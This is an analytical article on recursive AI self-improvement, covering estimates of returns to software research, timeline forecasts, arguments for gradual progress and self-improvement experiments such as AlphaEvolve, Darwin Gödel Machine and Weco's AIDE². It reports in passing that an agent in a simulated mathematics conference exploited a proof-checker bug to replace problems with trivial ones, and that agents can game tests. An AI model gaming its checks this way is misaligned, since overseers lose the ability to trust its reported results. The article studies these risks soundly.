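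The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for less compute. If it can't, then beyond some point no speed-up of researchers would be enough. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) replies that progress has already doubled without compute stopping it, though he thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later.

### Returns to software research

Cotra's estimate concerns the present. Whether progress will keep accelerating after AI has taken over all the research depends on the return to software research, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Progress will keep accelerating if r is above 1.

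Forethought started from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of input in several areas of AI. Such estimates usually divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs over the same period. Davidson and his co-author Houlden then adjusted for kinds of progress other than efficiency, among other things, and counted only cognitive input. Their estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, which lies between the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use and the 1.39 in Chan's working paper.

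The pace of progress would differ greatly across this range. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take about 11% less time than the one before, so ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about six times as long as the first doubling. At 3.6, each would take 39% less time. At 0.4, each would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and progress would soon become very slow. Forethought therefore gives only about a 50% chance that the software loop can accelerate by itself. That figure leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the overall chance is lower. The chance rises if AI also improves chips and builds the factories that make them, but those loops are slower.

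Forethought also thinks that acceleration would have a lot of room to continue. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in learning. Better software might close that gap and then make training another ten million times more efficient, a gain of about a trillionfold in total, though Forethought is very unsure about the gains beyond the brain's efficiency.

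Because many algorithmic advances help large training runs most, growth in training compute may have inflated estimates of r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model on three units of compute. Its 2025 methods would have needed ten units to match that model, so the efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. But if the company used its 2026 methods on one unit, the amount it used in 2025, the 2025 methods would need only 2.5 units to match the result, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

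Davidson considers this correction small and doubts that it would slow an intelligence explosion much. But if r is close to the threshold, the correction could determine whether one happens. If research inputs tripled over the same year, it would lower r from about 1.1 to 0.83. If the rumours he mentions of efficiency rising tenfold a year are correct, r would start at about 2.1, which leaves more room for error.

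METR's assessment has made Davidson moderately more confident of acceleration. He divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first link now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in capabilities brought a large rise in labour. He has raised his estimates of the other two links' strength only a little. He considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but thinks that whether progress then keeps accelerating could still "go either way".

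 Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is more confident than Davidson. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at almost all tasks before 2028.

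METR's assessment changed the forecasters' views more than any other evidence. They calculate from it that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines, and even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher sooner than the other forecasters did, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

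They reached the new dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capabilities-index point on research | July or December 2027 |
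| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on the same year of data from one company. The earliest date also comes from the model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues could not establish what was wrong with that model, and keeping only the runs that match the new figure does not fix it. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

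Their record so far is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. However, METR's estimate of AI's contribution to research would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

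The group's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although its members are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments did slow development, a missed date would be weak evidence of how strong the loop is.

### What would count against this view

The case for acceleration would suffer most if AI did more and more of the research while progress got no faster. A steady pace for a few months would prove little, because some extra labour is needed just to keep up as ideas get harder to find. But if researchers' measured speed-up rose from tenfold to fiftyfold and models still improved at only twice the old rate, the extra labour would only be offsetting diminishing returns. It would be worse for the case if progress fell back towards the old rate while compute kept growing as before.

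Companies could also test the returns directly. Davidson asks them to publish how well their newest algorithms perform at the previous year's scale of compute, which would remove the bias that larger training runs introduce. If r were clearly below 1 on such data, full automation might still bring a large one-off speed-up, but the software loop could not keep accelerating by itself.

The case can also be tested, more crudely, against its proponents' dates. If 2027 ends with neither a deliberate slowdown nor anything close to a superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been wrong. The broader view could still be right. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, and Patel allows until 2030 for AI to match the best human experts in every field.

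## The case that progress will stay gradual

Most people who expect gradual progress accept that AI helps to build better AI, but they doubt that the gains will compound. They have three different outcomes in mind, which debates about AI often conflate. AI might add to research without making it accelerate. It might accelerate research for a while and then reach a ceiling. Or research might keep accelerating inside AI companies while the wider economy takes decades to respond.

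The AI researcher Nathan Lambert comes closest to holding that the loop doesn't amplify. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, has described how it could hit a ceiling, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that it will run far enough to bring superintelligence soon. Arvind Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, stresses that society responds slowly. These positions need different evidence. For example, hospitals could be slow to adopt AI even if R were well above 1.

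### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, Lambert argues that an intelligence explosion rests on three assumptions: models keep producing better models, each model brings bigger improvements than the last, and this loop continues without losing efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but with such large losses that progress will look, in hindsight, more linear than exponential.

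Exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency appears as a straight line on the capabilities index. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, algorithms that become three times as efficient every year add about seven points a year to the index. Lambert's forecast would fail only if that line kept bending upwards. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled looks like such a bend. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to list its shares, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is a reason to check the figure, but not to think it wrong. Even if the figure is right, the line may have become steeper once and could now stay straight.

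Lambert argues that the loop isn't closed because people control the resources. AI systems now make local improvements that use less than $1 million of computing a day, and he thinks companies are unlikely to give them billions of dollars' worth for experiments that run from start to finish without people. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he also doubts that companies preparing to sell shares can keep spending the same proportion of their growing compute on internal research. He considers this friction minor. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute for coding agents also suggests that managers can move quickly when they see a benefit.

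Lambert objects to amplification on the grounds that AI systems can automate only narrow research. Agents can already lower a model's loss, which is its error at predicting text it hasn't seen, but a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and improve many measures at once. In post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model's other abilities must not suffer. He recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to search automatically for better model designs, caused excitement but never changed his own work as a doctoral student. He argues that a model that gets better at some tasks won't necessarily get better at building its successor.

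Patel takes up a similar objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Cindy Wu had argued that most of the work in AI is turning vague aims into measures that a model can't game. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how long an AI takes to master an unfamiliar video game, and that methods developed for one measure often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code.

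These examples show that narrow goals can produce general advances. But they are famous because they generalised, and many methods that improved a single score did not. An AI system that optimises thousands of scores still needs a way to tell which improvements will generalise.

### Thousands of similar agents

Lambert argues that the loop loses efficiency because extra agents repeat one another. Copies of one model tend to think of the same solutions. If a model were equally likely to propose any of 100 ideas, a hundred copies working independently would produce about 63 different ideas on average, and another hundred would add only about 23.

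Mixing models from different companies might help less than hoped. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, has observed that reinforcement learning (training by reward) narrows a model's range, so that its stories reuse the same themes and names. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), an account of a discussion on Patel's podcast, Schulman also worries that open-weight models have come to write like Claude because so many developers train them on its outputs. He was talking about writing, so research ideas may be more varied.

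Lambert also invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If n workers can share a fraction p of a job and the rest must happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

When agents can divide 90% of a project among themselves, ten agents make it 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, but the speedup can never exceed ten times. Lambert thinks the part they can't divide consists of the best researchers' intuition and the time experiments take. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, but few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same limit soon.

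This argument is strong when applied to adding copies of the same model, but weaker when applied to better models. If the next model could do half of the work that people still do in sequence, the maximum speed-up in this example would double to twentyfold. Agents can also avoid duplicating work by reading one another's results. Lambert's case therefore depends on research judgement improving slowly. In September he accepted that designing and testing experiments could soon become ten times faster, but not that forming hypotheses or building intuition could.

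### Research productivity in other industries

Lambert attributes these frictions to a "complexity brake", a term from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes, and pointed out that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are weak evidence, since they also depend on the law and on what companies choose to patent.

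Bloom and colleagues (2020), economists cited in *From AGI to ASI*, measured the effect more directly by comparing the number of researchers in a field with its progress. They found that productivity per researcher typically falls as a field matures. One of their cases is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, so each contributes about 94% less to the growth rate.

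If AI research follows the same pattern, AI labour might do no more than offset the rising difficulty once companies can no longer hire people and buy chips at recent rates. Lambert holds roughly this view, since he sees the loop mainly as a way to sustain progress while costs rise exponentially.

The chip figures don't show that such a loop must fade, however. Over about 45 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 22 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of transistor count. The same ratio in fully automated software research would be far above 1, the threshold for progress to keep accelerating. Chip progress didn't explode, because better chips did not supply a proportionate number of new researchers, whereas AI could.

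Moore's law is a favourable case, because few technologies have improved so fast for so long. The calculation also attributes all the progress to research, though it required enormous spending on factories too. Still, the case shows that a loop can sustain itself even as productivity per researcher falls.

*From AGI to ASI* argues that training more human researchers takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by diverting chips from other work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company could reach the same number in about 15 months without diverting any chips. The survey concludes that the rising difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly, but acknowledges that the additional researchers would still need experiments. Diverting chips also works only once, whereas the difficulty keeps growing.

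### Where amplification might stop

The same survey lists seven frictions that could slow the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and suggests what might counter each one:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training text grows more slowly than models' appetite for it | Generated data, simulations, methods that need less data |
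| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient methods |
| Paradigm | Large pretrained neural networks may never reach human-level generality | New methods, perhaps found with the help of weaker AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Better and cheaper artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones | Learning from direct interaction, large groups of agents |
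| Evaluation | Developers can't build good tests of superhuman ability fast enough | Tests that AI helps to write and mark |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public backlash lead to limits | Commercial and international competition |

The survey does not settle whether any of these would stop progress or only slow it, and it does not rule out continued acceleration. Several could stop a loop that had been amplifying its gains.

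The abstraction barrier is the most fundamental. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. *From AGI to ASI* considers it highly unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Patel proposes almost the same test as a measure of progress, asking how quickly an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could discover the theory. His version is easier because Newton had published his laws by then. There is probably too little text from the period to run either test properly, but narrower versions that remove one later discovery from the training data might be feasible.

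If AI systems need new concepts, they may have to test those concepts in physical experiments. Chemical reactions and organisms take time, so part of the self-improvement loop would move only as fast as laboratory science. This would affect hardware research more than software research, where most experiments run on computers. Even if each model reached such a limit, large groups of models might still achieve more than any one model could.

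Evaluation could fail much sooner. The survey describes a simulated mathematics conference at which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. A loop that selected its improvements with such a checker would record gains without becoming more capable. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, which suggests that AI could help police its own tests if it had a way to alert people.

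When Patel asked what would most likely explain the absence of an intelligence explosion by 2036, O'Neill answered that transformers trained with reinforcement learning may be far from the best learner that today's chips could run. Progress might then require a fundamentally new method, which current AI may be unable to help invent. O'Neill cites as a precedent the move from teaching AI through games to predicting the next word of large amounts of text, which he attributes to human intuition and not to optimisation. If current AI is unable to help, progress would slow, as it does near the limit in Burtsev's scenarios, until someone found the new method.

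On the same podcast, Schulman gave the less dramatic explanation that people might be impressed by a new model and then find it dull with use more often than expected, because models lack judgement in research and engineering. He expects AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work within three to four years, and was explaining how that forecast could fail.

### Erdil's odds

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo from late November, Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%. He means a loop in which AI systems use fixed compute and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data more and more efficiently, with gains that continue over many orders of magnitude before they taper off. Such a loop might compress ten years of progress into six months. Patel summarises Erdil as giving about a 20%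 chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Erdil's main reason is that the evidence doesn't justify higher odds. Published estimates of the return to software research support this modest claim. They fall on both sides of the threshold, and they come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so they are weak evidence about a loop with fixed compute.

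Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, after which progress would probably accelerate a lot. AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, would then disappear fairly quickly. This last step is open to doubt because it assumes that those weaknesses won't hold back the research meant to remove them.

The two men agreed that their probabilities do not differ hugely and that either figure justifies serious planning. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil expected human-level AI to take another three decades, but he now expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom Lambert quotes with approval, similarly expects no superintelligence within eight years, but he expects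 progress so fast that people who predicted it sooner will seem to have been right.

### A slow economy

In a debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan argued that AI is powerful but controllable, and slow to reshape society. He and Sayash Kapoor have called AI a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* describes a normal technology as one whose effects are profound but no larger than the internet's, and come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

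Today's economy gives this view some support. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that the well-defined coding tasks it excels at are a small fraction of an IT sector that makes up about 1% of the economy. But he argues that the loop needs only AI research to go quickly. If AI became very good at that one job, a single year could bring as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be far more general.

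That answers the claim that slow adoption elsewhere must hold back the loop, but it doesn't show that society would change quickly afterwards. Disappointing adoption could also eventually slow AI companies' research, because they need revenue from customers, or funding from investors who expect that revenue, to buy chips.

### What would count against this view

Lambert has said that foundational breakthroughs requiring imagination would change his mind. An AI system that invented a successor to today's reasoning models, without people suggesting the idea, would count. It would also answer O'Neill, because AI would have moved beyond a paradigm on its own. Another proof of a famous conjecture would be less relevant, since mathematicians had already stated the goal.

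Figures from inside the companies could provide an earlier warning. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), a podcast episode that Lambert hosted in September, JS Denain of Epoch AI suggested watching "compute multipliers", which measure how much computing power a new method saves. Speaking before METR's assessment, Denain did not consider the evidence the companies had published a strong sign of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. A sharp rise in these multipliers in several research teams at once would cast doubt on the claim that the loop doesn't amplify.

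Capability gains would provide a slower test. If a company's models gained 7 index points one year, 14 the next and 28 the year after, while its staff and compute grew at their usual rates, a one-time increase in pace could not explain the pattern. There could still be a ceiling at a higher level of capability. Refuting Narayanan's position would require different evidence, such as businesses run largely by AI displacing established rivals across many industries within a few years.

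## Do gains carry over when one AI improves another?

The two sides of the debate disagree about whether an AI system that has been improved by another then makes the next improvement larger, cheaper or faster. Researchers have begun to run small versions of this loop, in which they can fix the budget, count the rounds and compare the result with a baseline. These experiments have produced many real improvements, but few tested whether the improved system was also better at making improvements, and those that did had mixed results.

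### Better agents and better improvers

Suppose system A uses $1,000 of computing to produce system B, which is 10% better at a set of tasks. This shows only that A can improve another system. Sunehag proposes a stricter test, "positive recursive gain". First, A must have helped to produce B, meaning that changing some part of A would have changed the outcome. Second, B must make a comparable further improvement with less work than A needed, or a larger one with the same work and information. To count as recursive self-improvement, this pattern must continue along a chain of systems, with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work throughout.

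The word "comparable" matters because B starts closer to any fixed target than A did, so it would reach that target with less work even if it were no better at making improvements. Sunehag therefore measures each improvement relative to the system that made it.

If B can produce a system C that is another 10% better for $900, it passes. If B needs $1,200, it fails, for one of two reasons. B might be no better than A at improving AI systems, or it might be better but face a harder job, because A has already made the easy changes. To find out, an experimenter can have A try to improve B as well. Suppose A would need $1,500. The job has then become 50% more expensive for the same improver, and B offsets part of the increase by being 25% more productive than A. If nothing is lost in testing and deployment, the reproduction number for this step is

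R = ln 1.25 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 0.55

At a cost of $900, R would be about 1.26. Changing only the improver and keeping the same starting point therefore measures recursive gain alone, while comparing successive rounds also includes the effect of diminishing returns.

AI agents' results vary from run to run, so a single comparison can mislead. For such agents, Sunehag compares how much work each needs to reach the same success rate. Measuring this requires repeating the whole loop many times, which is expensive.

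### Faster software for training models

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, is the best-known case of AI speeding up the software that other models run on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the agent to calculations on encrypted data, sets out its cycle:

1. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
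2. The system draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models write changes to the code.
4. The computer compiles each new program and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best correct programs go back into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

To speed up Gemini's training, AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into smaller blocks. Its developers collected the sizes of real multiplications, used half to guide the search and held back the rest to test the result. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the kernel ran 23% faster with the new rule than with one written by human experts, which produced the 1% cut in Gemini's training time mentioned earlier. The work took days of automated experiments, compared with weeks of expert effort. The announcement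 doesn't give the cost of the search.

The two percentages imply that this kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, ordinary progress adds 1% in a little over three days. Saving the engineers' time may have been more valuable, since they could spend it on other research.

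It is hard to say whether the faster training made AlphaEvolve any better. Stronger models seem to make better improvers. When the developers replaced AlphaEvolve's mixture of large and small models with a single small one, it found worse algorithms for matrix multiplication. But a 1% saving would improve a model by far less than the difference between a small model and a leading one. By the earlier calibration, the saving would make later research only about 0.6% more productive, which is too small an effect for any experiment of this kind to detect.

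A year later, in May 2026, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing its next generation of AI chips. It had also cut unnecessary data writes in Spanner, Google's database system, by 20%, and the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. In genetics, AlphaEvolve helped reduce one type of DNA-sequencing error by 30%. The method works on many kinds of problem, as long as someone can write an evaluator for each.

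However, these are mostly first improvements to different pieces of software. The update gives no second figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether the gains in that loop grew, levelled off or shrank.

### Why a speed-up can run out

Cunningham and colleagues use kernels to explain why a loop that accelerates now may stop later. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, meaning half of what the chip could achieve in principle, it can at most double in speed. Suppose an AI system finds a 23% speed-up in each round, as AlphaEvolve did in its first:

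| Round | Efficiency afterwards | Largest further speed-up possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 61.5% | 63% |
| 2 | 75.6% | 32% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 7.5% |

A fourth round of the same size would require 114% efficiency, which is impossible. A better AI system could reach 100% sooner but not exceed it. If every operation in training ran at 50% efficiency and AI raised them all to 100%, training would take half as long. That would be a large saving, but if training efficiency triples every year, it equals less than eight months of ordinary progress. It could also happen only once for a given chip.

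A loop can also stall well before any such ceiling because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that are both necessary for training, whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two processes start with equal costs, and AI improves the efficiency of the second (A₂) but not the first (A₁). If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, and overall efficiency (A) rises by a factor of 1.8. Another tenfold improvement lowers the total only to 1.01 units, a further gain of 9%. However much the second process improves, overall efficiency cannot more than double.

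In the elasticity condition, the strength of the feedback includes an extra factor, ε(A, A₂), because better software helps to produce better models only to the extent that it raises overall efficiency. In this example, that factor equals the second process's share of the total cost, which starts at 50% and drops to 9% after the first tenfold improvement and 1% after the second. A loop that started far above the threshold would soon fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think spurts are likely, because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of model training than at others.

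They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take more resources to test. The spurt would then last until the parts that AI can't improve use most of the resources.

Training involves many components, though, and some kinds of algorithm have improved by several orders of magnitude. *From AGI to ASI* attributes past efficiency gains mostly to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer. If AI systems can move on to a new component whenever the old one is nearly perfect, the limits on each component matter much less. AlphaEvolve's spread from kernels to databases and chips mildly supports this, although people chose those targets.

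### Agents that rewrite agents

Scaffolds are easier to improve repeatedly than training software, because nobody has to train a new model between rounds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a deliberately simple coding agent. It ran on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round had the same steps:

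1. A fixed program chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent examined the logs of its own test run and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent wrote that feature into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted 10 coding tasks, and more if it did well.
5. The new agent joined the archive if it worked and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

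After 80 rounds, the system had raised its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing Python projects, from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The baselines are more informative than these totals. In one, the original agent made every modification, even after better agents had been produced. The full system did better than this baseline, which is direct evidence of recursive gain, because agents that were better at coding were also better at rewriting agents. In the other baseline, the agents always built on the most recent version and kept no archive. This also did worse than the full system, so the success depended partly on a search procedure that the agents could not change.

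Zhang and colleagues argue that a higher coding score directly reflects a greater ability to self-improve, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. This is plausible for an agent that starts this low, because the original lacked features that human engineers often build, such as good editing tools and ways of handling long inputs, and each generation had obvious things to add. Zhang and colleagues also found that the new features helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks, which suggests that the agents had not just learned to pass one test. But the underlying model's weights stayed frozen, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gains would have continued once the scaffold was good.

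Weco AI, which makes research agents, ran a harder test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Its system, AIDE², uses the two nested loops described earlier, in which one agent rewrites the program of a second agent that works on AI research tasks. The tasks were training models, designing algorithms for combinatorial problems and improving other agents' scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the agent that proposed the rewrites, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash powered the agents under test.

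The system ran for eight days without human help and accepted seven of the 99 rewrites it proposed. The best agent's score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The system also found improvements in two repeat runs, but accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

The successful rewrites were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The first two came within six proposals and the other five took another 79, so improvements did not come faster as the run went on. This is weak evidence about recursive gain, however, because Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting. The improved agents only supplied the code it worked on in the next round.

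When a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, the record tends to rise even if none of the changes help. Weco therefore tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 proposals | After 85 proposals | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
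| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The improvements transferred even to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. In all three forecasting runs, both improved agents found nearly the same changes to the forecasting model, while the results of the starting agent and the human-built agent varied widely. The final agent was also less likely than the first to game its tests in a separate set of kernel tasks. But most of the gain on these benchmarks came by proposal 47. After that, only the contest score improved by more than chance could easily explain.

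The final agent's code suggests why the gains might level off. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into most prompts, so they kept growing. The final agent uses short summaries instead, and its prompts are typically about one-fiftieth the size on two of the benchmarks. With a fixed budget, smaller prompts allow more attempts. But a saving of this size is available only once, just as a kernel can't run faster than its chip allows. The final agent also tries several broad strategies in parallel, whereas the starting agent kept refining its best solution. That change may leave more room for further improvement.

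Weco then ran an "ignition test", which swaps the improver as in the example of A and B. The agent from proposal 47 did the rewriting in three new runs, and the human-built agent did it in three others. All six runs started from the same code and lasted 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The runs with the improved agent came close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but Weco considers the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

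Repeating the test enough times would be very expensive. Evaluating one agent on three of the four outside benchmarks can cost up to $875 under the spending caps, and each 50-step run also requires grading dozens of agents several times each on the selection tasks.

The agent from proposal 47 had matched or beaten the human-built agent on all four outside benchmarks, so Weco had found a better research agent that was not detectably better at improving research agents. The apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result may come from the experiments' different starting points. Zhang and colleagues compared their improved agents with a very basic one, while Weco compared its agent with the product of two years' engineering, and both of Weco's agents used the same strong model. A better scaffold may help a lot when the old one is poor but very little when it is already good. All the final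 scores in Weco's experiments, including the 0.778 of the first run, were also close together, which may mean that the scaffold had nearly reached the best that Gemini 3 Flash could do on those tasks and budgets.

Newer systems are meant to select directly for the ability to improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by the success of all their descendants, which helps when a mediocre agent has strong descendants. HyperAgents lets agents rewrite the routine that proposes changes, which many earlier systems kept fixed. Both approaches address weaknesses in the earlier designs, but a frozen model would still limit what they could achieve.

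### Models that set each other's tasks

Loops that change a model's weights can avoid this limit. Two examples are Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the 2025 systems described earlier. Absolute Zero checks its own tasks by running code. In R-Zero, a Challenger sets problems for a Solver. Each round of training improves the Challenger and then the Solver, and the next round's problems target the improved Solver.

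Training with a Challenger should work better than training on a fixed set of problems, because the Challenger can keep finding harder ones as the model improves. In group-relative training, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time on a problem that the model solves half the time, but 66% of the time on one that it solves 95% of the time. As the model improves, it therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of problems.

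This would prevent one kind of slowdown, but it isn't enough for recursive gain. A pair could improve by two points every round on the same training budget. To test whether gains carry over, an experiment would have to take the Challengers from the first and fifth rounds, let both adjust to the same Solver, and then give them equal training budgets. If the later Challenger produced a larger improvement, the gains would have carried over. Liu and colleagues describe R-Zero as improving both task-setting and problem-solving, but both could improve whether the gains grow, stay the same or shrink from round to round.

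How long the gains last probably depends on where the correct answers come from. Zhang and colleagues point to programs that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves. The rules of a game determine the winner however strong the players are, so the feedback stayed correct as the programs improved. Absolute Zero gets similarly reliable feedback by running code, but only for tasks that a program can check.

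Without an outside check, a system might treat the Solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose that answer is right for 80% of the problems in the first round. The other 20% then train the Solver to repeat its mistakes. If the Challenger sets harder problems as the Solver improves, the share of wrong answers could rise to 30% or 40%, and at some point training might do more harm than good, reversing the gains. Liu and colleagues warn that repeated updates can degrade a model's abilities, and that changes to different parts of a system can interfere with one another.

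Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), makes a similar point about open-ended loops in general. Yang says the process may stop after the first round if an AI system can't tell whether its own work is good. That is too pessimistic for mathematics and programming, where computers can check many of the answers, but more convincing for tasks such as judging a research plan.

### Agents that train other models

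In 2026, researchers began to combine these approaches by having agents train other models. *SIA* (2026), a summary in An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, describes a system from Hexo Labs and the University of Oxford that changes both an agent's scaffold and its weights. The agent runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 directs the changes and supplies feedback. According to the summary, changing both the scaffold and the weights achieves gains that changing only one does not. This matters for the ceilings described above because training might still help after the easy scaffold improvements have run out.

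However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improves the smaller agent but gets no improvement in return. As in the earlier model of two systems, one-way help can't raise the joint reproduction number above that of the stronger system alone. To close the loop, the trained agent would have to take over Claude's role in a later round and do it better than Claude.

Other 2026 projects cover more of the training process. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* mentions systems that generate training data, choose pretraining text or use a finished model to improve the pretraining of another. *Oral Session II* (2026), from a workshop on recursive self-improvement at the machine-learning conference ICLR, included a talk on PostTrainBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can automate post-training.

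Another obstacle is scale. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Experiments on small models need less compute, which is a strong reason to use them in an automated loop. If many of the methods the loop finds fail at full size, it can produce rapid gains on small models but improve the next leading model only a little. Pass-through would then be low even though the agents had become much better at the experiments.

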